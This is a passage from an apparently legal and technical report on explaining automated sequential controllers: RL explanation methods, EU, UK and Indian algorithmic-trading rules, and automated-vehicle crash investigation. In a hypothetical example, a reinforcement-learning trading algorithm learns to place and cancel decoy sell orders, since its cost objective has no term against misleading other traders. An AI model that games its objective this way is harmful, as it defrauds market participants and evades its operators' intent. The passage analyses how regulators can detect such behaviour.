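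| B at 18:00, then stay with the home already cut | 0 kWh | 20.4 kWh | The cut at 18:00 alone |
| The controller's own policy | 20.4 kWh | 0 kWh | None |

The arithmetic is exact in every row, so it can't determine which row is right. An operator that used its own policy as the reference would find that no action had made A worse off. An owner who thinks that neighbours should take turns would naturally use alternation as the reference, but someone has to defend that as a view about fairness. The drivers' foundation suing Uber over lost earnings faces a similar choice of reference.

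Chance adds another term. Suppose the overload had an even chance of ending at 20:00 but continued. Under alternation, A would have expected to lose 6.8 kWh before 20:00 and, on average, 1.7 kWh afterwards, or 8.5 kWh in all. A actually lost 20.4 kWh, which is 11.9 kWh more. The controller's choices still account for 10.2 kWh, and the remaining 1.7 kWh is bad luck. In general,

outcome − v(s₀) = sum of the advantages + sum of the luck terms,

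where the luck at each step is rₜ₊₁ + v(sₜ₊₁) − q(sₜ, aₜ), the difference between what happened and what was to be expected after that action. Discounting only gives later terms a smaller weight.

Separating luck from choice helps when the operator and the person affected disagree about whose fault a bad episode was, but it requires knowing how likely the other possibilities were. The charging example has two homes and simple arithmetic. For a car in traffic or an order on an exchange, v and q would be estimates from a model, and an error in the model would shift blame between the controller and chance.

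### Summaries, trees and rules for whole policies

An operator cannot explain a policy by averaging SVERL's explanations of behaviour over many actions. Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's contribution averages to exactly zero over the states a controller visits, because the contributions measure departures from the controller's average behaviour, which cancel out.

One alternative is to show people examples. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, selects video clips of the moments with the largest gap between the best and the worst action. The clips are faithful in that they show real behaviour, but viewers have to infer the policy from them and see only what the selection rule picks out. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose the clips instead. A user can request clips in which a simulated car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4, and the program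 searches a library of recordings for matches. In the charging scheme, A's owner could use such a system to request recordings of every evening when B plugged in first.

Another alternative is distillation, or training a simple model to imitate the complicated one. Researchers run the controller, record each state and the action it took, and fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. Anyone can then follow the tree's yes-or-no questions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) did this for three games, using recordings of 1,000 episodes.

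The trees did well in two of the games, scoring almost exactly as well as the original policies in *Ms. Pac-Man* and reaching 99% and 103% of their scores in *Road Runner*. A third policy took the same action throughout each of these games, so any imitation matched it trivially. In the moon-landing game, the tree that imitated one policy chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the policy's return. A logistic regression, another simple kind of model, agreed with the same policy in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of its return.

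An imitation that does nearly twice as well as the original is still a poor explanation of it. The two figures also show why agreement on single actions is weak evidence of agreement over a whole episode. A wrong action leads to a state that the original would not have reached, where the imitation has had less training and may go wrong again. Qian and colleagues describe errors accumulating in this way in their third kind of model, a linear regression, which crashed the lander so badly that its return fell far below zero.

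A tree can also have the wrong rule even when it agrees closely with the controller. A tree for the charging controller might contain only the rule "cut the home that plugged in first". It would match all 36 actions on A's evening and on every similar evening, but leave out the switching penalty. The difference would appear only if something unusual happened, such as the first car leaving and coming back. An operator that sent A's owner this tree would be describing a policy it does not run, despite the tree's perfect fidelity score.

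Presentation introduces further gaps. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels to fit the page, but the scores come from the full trees. In the two arcade games, the trees test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, for example by checking whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81, and nobody has given those numbers a meaning. The researchers also used a language model to turn a path through a tree into prose. For one *Ms. Pac-Man* state, the text described the agent as highly certain. This description was based on the fact that 99.7% of the recorded examples on that branch had the same action, which measures how well the tree separated its examples by action, not how certain the original policy was.

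Logical rules are a third form of policy explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) choose a vocabulary of facts about the environment, such as "a shelf ready for delivery is one cell to the north", and translate recorded states and actions into it. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for these examples. Under one such rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

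Such rules are easy to read, and most of the warehouse rules look sensible. But Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules implied the action that the robots took, and the rate peaked at almost 30%, up from about 8% early in training. It was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving, perhaps because a robot can reach the same place in many ways, such as by making three left turns instead of a right turn. The rate fell when they tried the rules in larger warehouses. Even 30% overstates how well the rules match the robots' behaviour, since the measure doesn't penalise rules for implying actions that the robots did not take. For example, a rule to always move forward would match every forward move.

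In the same experiment, the rules also kept changing after the robots' average reward had levelled off. If a controller keeps learning and its operator monitors only performance, the operator could therefore keep sending out explanations of a policy the controller no longer follows.

Rachum and colleagues argue that people often want an explanation of a behaviour, meaning a pattern of actions that recurs across episodes, rather than of a single episode or a whole policy. They imagine a music service that responds to a tenth of all requests by playing *The Final Countdown*. No single play needs explaining, because the song itself is fine, and most of the policy is irrelevant to the problem. They define a behaviour as any number m(π) that can be calculated from the policy π and rises as the pattern gets stronger.

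One such number for the charging controller is the probability that it cuts the home already on reduced power, which would be 1. Another is the probability that it cuts A when the two homes differ only in their addresses, which should be one half. If the operator published both numbers, people could tell whether the controller penalises switching or keeps a list of addresses, which they cannot tell from the log of A's evening. Rachum and colleagues define what to measure and suggest how to adapt three existing methods to explain it, but they have not built such a method.

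### Whether explanations help people

Earlier studies had found that HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people understand a controller's strategy. Amitai and colleagues compared these summaries with searchable clips in a task with a known answer. They built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to collide with other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify what triggered the collision attempts. Eight could search for clips, while five watched clips HIGHLIGHTS had selected. Each student proposed explanations after seeing two videos, tested them with the assigned system, and gave a final answer, scored out of three.

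The average score of the students who could search rose from 1.0 to 1.88 points, and four of the eight named the exact trigger. The HIGHLIGHTS group's average fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and one of the five named the trigger. Three members of that group proposed the right trigger but then rejected it for a vaguer one. They could not request the clips that would have confirmed it, and HIGHLIGHTS tended to show moments close to a crash but not what led up to them.

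The final scores are weak evidence because there were only thirteen people and one group started well ahead of the other. How the students used the clips is more informative. Those who could search the clips were able to look for evidence against their own theory, while those given someone else's selection, even a sensible one, were not. A person contesting a decision needs to be able to look for evidence against the operator's account in the same way.

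Amitai and colleagues also ran a larger study with 40 people from the general public. On four of six multiple-choice questions about what a search meant, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that lay people can learn to use the system with ten minutes of training, but it doesn't show that they understood the car any better.

The same gap affects the human study by Qian and colleagues. They gave 50 participants a decision tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* and asked which action the tree would choose, which tests whether people can read a tree. In the moon-landing game, the tree and the original policy disagreed in 22% of states, so someone who read the tree perfectly would still be wrong about the policy in those states.

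*CausalXRL* (2026) tested whether participants given graphs of cause and effect for an agent in a strategy game could predict its behaviour. Those with the graphs got 8 of 8 predictions right, compared with 4 of 8 in the control group, though the paper describes this evidence as exploratory. The participants also gave high ratings for trust, and one said the links in the graph inspired more confidence than a list of Shapley values.

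Trust ratings are common in this research, but they can be misleading for legal purposes. An explanation of a faulty or unfair controller ought to lower trust in it. An explanation that raises trust no matter what the controller does would be the calming kind that Metikoš warned about in the GDPR context.

### Using these methods to answer a legal request

All of these experiments used games or small simulations, mostly with clear rules and a score. Energy systems have received a little attention. For example, Qian and colleagues list a 2024 method that learns decision trees for a simulated home energy system. None of the user studies asked people about a decision that had affected them, or measured whether an explanation helped them spot an error or decide whether to complain. There is no direct evidence yet that any of these methods would give A's owner what the law intends.

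An operator that must describe the procedure "actually applied" should also be wary of trees or rule sets that imitate the policy. Before relying on one, the operator could at least run it through the evening in question and check that it reproduces all 36 actions. This would catch a rule that is wrong for A's case, but not one that is right by coincidence. For a counterfactual about the whole evening, the operator should rerun the real policy, because the imitation may respond differently to the change.

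Rerunning an evening requires the policy version in use at the time, the starting state, and a simulation of how the cars and the transformer respond. These are easy to provide for two chargers. But if the controller has kept learning, the version from last November may no longer exist unless the operator saved a copy, and no method can explain that version's decisions with any certainty by examining a different one.

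The problem of imitation disappears if the operator lets the simple model control the chargers. When a decision tree makes the decisions, the tree is necessarily a faithful explanation of them. The results of Qian and colleagues suggest that the loss in performance varies widely, from almost nothing in *Road Runner* to between a fifth and more than half of the return in the moon-landing game. An operator can measure that loss in simulation before installing anything. If a readable policy protects the transformer as well as a neural network does, it is hard to justify using the network and then trying to reconstruct the reasons for its decisions when a household asks.

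## Trading algorithms: what regulators and courts have accepted

Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to tell regulators which algorithm was responsible for an automated trade. The duty comes from the technical standards under MiFID II, the main EU directive on investment firms and trading venues, and its companion regulation, MiFIR. These rules are meant to prevent market manipulation and disorder, so the information goes to regulators and to the firm's own staff. The rules don't give the other party to the trade a right to an explanation.

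The EU's rules on algorithmic trading cover more systems than Article 22 of the GDPR does. Trading is algorithmic if software sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. This holds even if a trader approves each order before it goes out, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide from the EU's financial markets regulator. Under the GDPR, by contrast, real human review takes a decision outside Article 22. Using software only to alert a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as a person then decides how to place the order.

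In this invented example, a firm trades with its own money. One program, the investment algorithm, decides to buy 100,000 shares at about €20 each. A second program, the execution algorithm, splits the purchase into orders of 500 shares and chooses when to send them. By the close, it has bought all the shares in 200 trades. It has also sent 50 orders to sell 5,000 shares each and cancelled all of them before anyone could buy.

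### Naming the algorithm behind an order

The firm must report its trades to the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, each report has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one responsible for executing the trade. If several algorithms were involved in the execution, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it has set in advance.

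A cancelled order is not a transaction, so the reports in the example would show 200 purchases and no sell orders. The sell orders would appear only in order records, which trading venues must keep for every order they receive. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580*, known as RTS 24, requires venues to record the same two identities. Article 17 of MiFID II also requires firms that use high-frequency techniques to keep their own time-sequenced records.

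| Data | 200 purchases | 50 cancelled sell orders | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction reports | Included | Missing | Regulator |
| Venue's order records | Included | Included | Trading venue |
| Firm's order records, if it trades at high frequency | Included | Included | Firm, which must give them to the regulator on request |

The European Commission says transaction reports name algorithms because a person or an algorithm that makes trading decisions may be responsible for market abuse. An algorithm cannot be fined, but regulators can use its name to find the people responsible for it. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets the organisational rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It requires a firm's compliance staff to be in contact at all times with those responsible for each algorithm. The firm must also be able to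 cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and for that purpose it must know which algorithm sent each one.

High-frequency firms must keep their order records for five years. For each initial decision to deal, RTS 6 prescribes 28 fields, including the instrument, the price, the quantity, the responsible person or algorithm, and the time in a format that allows for microseconds. No field covers the reason for the decision or the market data the algorithm used. The records can therefore be far more precise than the charging controller's log of 36 cuts without explaining any of the orders.

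### Adding up child orders

Traders call the whole purchase of 100,000 shares the parent order and the pieces of 500 the child orders. Suppose the firm wanted only 10,000 shares but someone typed an extra zero. If the firm's only safeguard is a limit of 6,000 shares per order, every child order passes.

A firm that checks only the child orders does not meet ESMA's supervisory expectations. It should also apply its limits to the parent order. A limit of 50,000 shares for a whole purchase, for example, would catch the extra zero. The firm should also track the total that the execution algorithm has sent, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps buying after reaching 100,000.

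Trading supervisors thus accept that a run of actions can be unacceptable even though each action is harmless, a point still contested under Article 22 of the GDPR. They have an easier task than the judges in the Uber case, because the parent order fixes where the run starts and ends. They are also preventing damage to a market, and don't have to decide whether a particular person has acquired a right.

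Some trading has no parent order. A market maker, for example, quotes prices to buy and sell throughout the day without a target for how many shares to end up with. For such cases, RTS 6 has controls that cover other stretches of the trading sequence. Price limits must apply both to single orders and over a specified period. The system must also switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm chooses the period and the number.

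The throttle is relevant to sequential controllers in general because it forces a person to review a run of actions when reviewing each one would be impractical at trading speed. A similar rule could have stopped the charging controller after, for example, twelve cuts in a row to the same home, and an engineer would then have had to find out why it kept choosing A.

It is less certain how well these controls work in practice. In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, ESMA and the national regulators jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but ESMA found that firms often implemented and governed them differently, and not always robustly.

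### Describing a strategy that nobody wrote

Article 17 of MiFID II also covers a trading system's policy. A regulator may require a firm to describe the nature of its algorithmic trading strategies, the parameters and limits that apply to its system, its main risk controls and how it has tested the system. The regulator can ask for further information at any time.

MiFID II does not define a single strategy. According to ESMA, some firms may treat trading in many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. ESMA's briefing now defines a strategy as the logic one or more algorithms use to make choices in pursuit of a particular trading objective without human direction. A strategy must result in observable trading behaviour, and supervisors must be able to distinguish it from the firm's other strategies. In the terms used for the charging controller, this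 definition covers a policy together with its objective.

A firm can describe its limits, controls and tests exactly even if the policy is a neural network that nobody can read. It will find the strategy itself harder to describe. Suppose that engineers trained the execution algorithm by reinforcement learning to complete its purchase by the close at the lowest possible cost,

C = Σ qᵢ(pᵢ − p₀),

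where qᵢ is the number of shares bought in trade i, pᵢ is the price paid and p₀ is the price at the start. They also let it place and cancel orders on both sides of the market. Large sell orders make other traders expect the price to fall. If 50 such orders push the price down from €20.00 to €19.99, the firm saves €1,000 on 100,000 shares. The formula has no term for misleading other traders, so training would reinforce the habit of placing sell orders and cancelling them, although no engineer had ever thought of it.

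If the regulator asks for the nature of this strategy, the firm can truthfully answer "execution optimisation", which is one of ESMA's own examples of a trading objective. That answer would not reveal the sell orders. A more useful description would include the formula, the actions open to the algorithm and some measurements of its behaviour. These measurements could follow Rachum and colleagues, who define a behaviour as a number calculated from the policy. One such number is the share of sell orders that the algorithm cancels within a second of completing a purchase. If that share is close to 100%, the regulator has found the pattern without examining the network.

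Order records would also show the pattern, but not whether anyone intended it. A programmer who wrote an explicit instruction to place decoy orders could produce exactly the same 250 orders, but the code would then be good evidence of intent. With a learned policy, the code shows only what the engineers rewarded and which actions they allowed. To establish intent, a court would need other evidence, such as test results, the alerts staff received, and how long they left the algorithm running after seeing them.

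This gap matters less for the firm's own duties. Under Article 17, the firm must have effective controls to ensure that nobody can use its trading systems for a purpose contrary to EU market abuse law. RTS 6 also requires the firm's development and testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". A firm that defends itself by saying nobody intended the sell orders comes close to admitting a breach of this second duty. A regulator can therefore act on poor testing or weak controls without first determining what anyone intended.

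The strategy's description must still be good enough for someone to notice unintended behaviour. Testers can compare what a hand-written algorithm does with what the program was supposed to do, but a learned policy has no such specification unless the firm writes one. "Buy cheaply and finish by the close" does not rule out the sell orders, but adding "Never place a sell order while buying" would, and testers can check that rule without understanding the network.

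### Replaying a trading day

Neither Article 17 nor RTS 6 expressly requires a firm to explain in writing why a bad trading day happened, but RTS 6 does require much of the monitoring and data analysis needed to do so. A firm's surveillance system must cover all its orders and be able to replay and analyse order and transaction data afterwards. It must produce alerts about possible manipulation by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if part of the process is manual. Separate real-time monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of an event.

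An investigator watching a replay of this kind could see the 50 sell orders appear and disappear between the purchases, and would probably suspect a connection. To test that suspicion, the investigator would need to know what the purchases would have cost if the algorithm had placed no sell orders, which the replayed record doesn't show.

An investigator can't measure the effect of the sell orders by removing them and rerunning the purchases against the recorded prices. The recorded price is €19.99 because of the sell orders, and it stays at €19.99 when the investigator deletes them. The replay would therefore put their effect at zero, although they saved the firm €1,000.

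The charging example had the same problem when someone changed the order of plugging in at 19:00 but kept the earlier part of the evening fixed. That was easy to solve because two chargers and a transformer respond predictably. On an exchange, the investigator would need a model of how other traders, including other firms' algorithms, react to large sell orders. The firm and the regulator could each build a reasonable model and get different figures. The recorded prices are probably good enough for a single order of 500 shares in a busy market, since an order that small hardly moves them. The recorded prices are least reliable when the algorithm itself moved the market, which is also when people most want an explanation.

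RTS 6 already requires firms to test their algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and firms could use that environment for such experiments. But the separation is meant to keep tests from disturbing the market, and RTS 6 doesn't require the test environment to reproduce other traders' reactions.

### When the policy keeps changing

As with the charging controller, explaining an old order requires the version of the policy that produced it. RTS 6 requires firms to record every material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. An investigator can usually tell which version was running by comparing these records with the time of the order. The regulation does not expressly require the firm to keep a working copy of that version, so the investigator may be unable to run the old policy again.

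The identifier that RTS 22 requires for a trading algorithm may not distinguish a retrained model from its predecessor. It must be unique for each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, and the firm must use it consistently for the algorithm or version to which it first assigned it. Retraining a neural network changes its weights but can leave the surrounding program and the stated strategy unchanged. A firm could argue that the old identifier still applies. One identifier would then cover a series of policies that behave differently.

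ESMA treats a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must test again after a material change. In its briefing, ESMA considers retesting good practice after certain changes, including retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose the execution algorithm retrains every night and its average order, initially 500 shares, grows by 1% each time. After 70 trading days the average order is just over 1,000 shares, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2.01. A firm that compares each version with the previous night's will never see a difference of more than 1%. If it instead compares each version with the last one it tested, and retests when the difference exceeds 10%, it will retest after the tenth night.

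Order size is easy to measure, but a firm that tracks only that can miss other changes in a policy that keeps learning. The policy could gradually place more decoy sell orders while its average purchase stayed at 500 shares. The firm would do better to track several behaviours, including some it hopes never to see.

### Who has to understand the algorithm

The closest thing to a duty to explain AI-based trading comes from an older rule in RTS 6 that doesn't mention AI. The rule requires a firm's compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading algorithms operate, and to be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA concludes from this rule that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms are responsible for being able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The law firm Linklaters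 also highlights this point in its summary, *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

Requiring a "general understanding" of an algorithm is much weaker than requiring it to be "explainable". A compliance officer could have a general understanding of the execution algorithm by knowing that it is a neural network, that its training minimised C, and that it may not send more than 6,000 shares in one order. Those facts do not explain why it sent a particular order at 14:03. Since the briefing is not binding, a firm could argue that RTS 6 requires only a general understanding.

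ESMA's reading is still better where the general account leaves out something that matters for compliance. The officer's job is to recognise possible abuse, which they can't do if they know the objective but not the pattern of sell orders. Under RTS 6, risk and compliance staff must also have enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. This suggests that an explanation is adequate if it lets the officer decide, when an alert comes in, whether the behaviour is normal for that strategy.

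AI often produces the trading signal, and conventional software places the order. ESMA describes firms that use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI in this way, with the software often acting on the signals without human intervention. The last step is simple to explain: the software bought because the signal rose above its threshold. That explanation has the same defect as telling home A's owner that the transformer was overloaded. ESMA expects firms to allow for the full range of possible signals when they set their trading limits.

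A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible under RTS 6, and ESMA expects it to keep an adequate understanding of the algorithm's design, testing and operation. The contract should give the firm access to the test documents and records, and let it stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. For grid operators, the AI Act mainly obliges the supplier to provide instructions. Financial firms have a stronger reason than grid operators to demand information before they sign, because the regulator will question them.

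Each year a firm has to review and validate its algorithms and strategies in a self-assessment report that senior management approves. ESMA wants national regulators to check how firms have taken their use of AI into account in these self-assessments. The report stays within the firm unless a regulator asks to see it.

The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and experience there suggests that some firms struggle even with conventional algorithms. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined a sample of firms that trade on their own account. According to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the weaknesses it found included outdated or incomplete documentation, inconsistent test records and compliance staff with varying technical knowledge. A method for interpreting neural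 networks will not help much if a firm's documents are out of date.

### India's white-box and black-box algorithms

In February 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued the circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, which divides algorithms into two categories based on whether their logic is disclosed. According to a summary by the professional news site ABCAUS, the logic of a white-box algorithm is disclosed and replicable, while users of a black-box algorithm don't know its logic and can't replicate it.

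In India, anyone who provides a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep "a detailed research report" for each algorithm. The provider must also confirm to the exchanges that the report exists, according to the clause quoted in the National Stock Exchange's FAQ (NSE, 2025). The clause does not require the provider to give the report to investors. In this respect, the report resembles the technical documentation under the AI Act.

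Whether an algorithm counts as a white box or a black box depends on what the provider discloses, not on whether anyone can understand it. A one-line rule, such as "buy when the price has fallen for three days", is a black box if the provider keeps it secret. A neural network with millions of published weights could arguably be a white box, because anyone could copy it and get the same orders, even though nobody could say why it made them. The network would then be exempt from the research report, although it needs one more than the simple rule does. SEBI could close this gap by asking whether users can both replicate the logic and understand it.

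If the logic of a black-box algorithm changes, the provider has to register it as a new algorithm. ABCAUS's summary refers to "any change in the logic", which is stricter than ESMA's test of material change. This requirement would be simple to apply to a hand-written rule. Read literally, it would require 70 registrations in 70 trading days for a policy that retrains every night, unless SEBI took "the logic" to mean the learning method and not the resulting policy. In that case, the first registration would cover all later policies and the requirement would achieve little. A threshold based on measured changes in behaviour would work better than either reading.

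The industry had difficulty with the timetable. SEBI had planned to apply the circular from 1 August 2025 but moved the date to 1 October after representations from brokers and algorithm vendors. SEBI (2025) extended the deadline again in a circular on 30 September.

### Secrecy and cost

Trading firms have a reason to keep their strategies secret. A competitor who knew that the execution algorithm still had 60,000 shares to buy could buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Explaining decisions publicly therefore costs a trading firm much more than it costs a network operator, whose chargers have no competitors.

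The EU rules largely avoid the conflict between explanation and secrecy by limiting who receives the information. Under Article 17, the firm describes its strategies to its home regulator, which passes the description to the regulator of a foreign trading venue on request, but other traders receive nothing. India instead lets black-box providers keep their logic from users but requires them to document it. In both systems, firms can limit who sees the account of their policy, but they must still have one. The CJEU took a similar approach to trade secrets under the GDPR when it required companies to show disputed information to an authority or court.

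These rules limit who can see this information, so a pension fund that suspects an algorithm is moving prices against it has no right to the algorithm's order records or to a description of its strategy. The fund has to persuade a regulator to investigate. The regulator can do this better than the fund could because it can compare orders from many firms, but the fund may never learn what the regulator found.

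ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on three EU reporting regimes, which cover transactions in financial instruments, derivatives, and securities lending and similar deals. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey in three ways. Firms objected most to frequent, uncoordinated rule changes, to reporting the same trade under several regimes, and to having both sides of a trade report it and then reconcile their reports.

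None of these objections is about having to name an algorithm. ESMA found that the costs come mainly from overlap between the regimes, not from the volume of data. It recommends a single system in which firms report each trade once, and expects this to cut annual costs by 22% to 24%. A year earlier, it had decided against amending RTS 22 and RTS 24 separately because piecemeal changes would not fix the overlap (*Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24*, 2025).

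In the meantime, ESMA has listed optional fields that national regulators should no longer prioritise, including the one that marks short sales. The list does not include the two fields that identify the person or algorithm behind a trade. ESMA also intends to cut the period during which firms must normally correct old transaction reports from five years to three, but firms must still keep the underlying records for five years. This is a sensible compromise for anyone investigating an algorithm, because the firm must keep the evidence even when it no longer has to resubmit the report.

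The UK is making deeper cuts to transaction reporting. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) reduces the fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 from April 2028, and the regulator expects all its changes together to save firms more than £100 million a year. The fields for the investment and execution decision-makers remain in use. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) describes a new code that trading venues can enter in those fields to show that a natural person made the decision, without having to identify that person. The code covers only human decisions, so a venue cannot use it to leave an algorithm unnamed.

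## Automated vehicles: what regulators and courts have accepted

Trading firms describe their algorithms to regulators in confidence, but some of the most detailed explanations of automated driving are public. They include the US government's investigation of a fatal crash and a manufacturer's account of the software fault behind a recall. These explanations exist because safety authorities need them to approve vehicles, investigate crashes and order repairs, and anyone can read them without invoking a right to an explanation. The AI Act gives an injured pedestrian no such right against a carmaker, and a court may well decide that a swerve is not a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

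### The safety case

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and the regulation is built around a "safety case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on a parallel draft, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the regulation as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

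The parallel text, a proposed global technical regulation that countries may write into their own law, gives more detail on what manufacturers must do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, document that it can safely perform the entire driving task, and keep monitoring it after it goes into use. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that both texts rely more on these methods than on strict pass/fail tests.

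A pass/fail test checks a few actions in one scene, such as braking for a dummy on a crosswalk, and a car that passes may still fail when the dummy stands somewhere else. A safety case is about the policy, so the manufacturer has to argue that the policy will also cope with scenes nobody has tested. That makes the safety case a justification in the terms used earlier, although a good one will also explain how the software works. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the claims and gathers the evidence, so an assessor has to notice what the argument leaves out.

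The US has relied much less on approval in advance. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving. Companies could choose whether to send the government a safety self-assessment, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) recommended requiring one from companies that test on public roads. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the federal government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

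### Crash reports and recorders

American regulators get much of their information about crashes through a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. This applies both to automated driving systems and to driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. For automated driving systems, companies must also report within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and must report many lesser crashes monthly. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

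The order covers an episode that starts 30 seconds before the crash begins. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from then until the crash ended. The 30 seconds matter because people often grab the wheel at the last moment. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, that the NTSB investigated, the human operator switched off the automated system by steering 0.02 seconds before impact. If companies had to report only crashes in which the system was on at impact, they could have left that one out.

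The order also counts a vehicle as involved if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, even if it touched nothing. Reporting still requires a collision, so a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing does not have to appear in any crash report if no collision results.

Companies do not have to explain in a crash report why the software acted as it did. The form has a narrative field where they could do so, but they may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that this lets companies withhold critical details. The objection is strongest for the narrative, because a vehicle's damage and its movement before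 the crash reveal little about why the software acted as it did.

Data recorders in the vehicle have a different gap: they can show how it moved without showing why. The test car in Tempe was a modified Volvo, and its factory-fitted modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, mostly about the car's motion. The car slowed from about 44 to 40 mph shortly before it hit the pedestrian because it was approaching a planned right turn at the next junction. From the motion data alone, it could seem to have been reacting to her.

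Investigators knew this only because Uber, which ran the test, had fitted its own equipment to record what the software detected, how it classified each object, where it expected the object to go and what it planned to do. The new UN rules will make some such recording compulsory. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says vehicles must be able to record safety-relevant data on the system's performance, although negotiators still had to settle the technical provisions on data when the draft came out. How well those records can explain a crash will depend on whether "performance" includes the software's predictions and rejected plans as well as the vehicle's speed and steering.

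### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. That was more than twice the distance the car needed to stop, even within the software's own limits on braking.

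The log shows what the software made of her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Along the next lane or stationary |
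| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict where something is going, software can calculate its speed from its past positions and extend the movement forward:

future position = present position + speed × time.

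Whenever Uber's software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's past positions. It could not calculate a speed from the single position that remained, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. Judging from the width of the road, the woman was walking at roughly 1.5 metres per second. She therefore covered about 3.9 metres in the last 2.6 seconds, almost the width of a lane. That was enough to take her into the car's path from the next lane, where a prediction of no movement would have placed her.

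Even when a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, another rule kept the software from predicting that the pedestrian would cross. The software assigned each type of object a likely goal, and for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to travel along the lane. So whenever it detected her moving, it predicted that she would move parallel to the car. It had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

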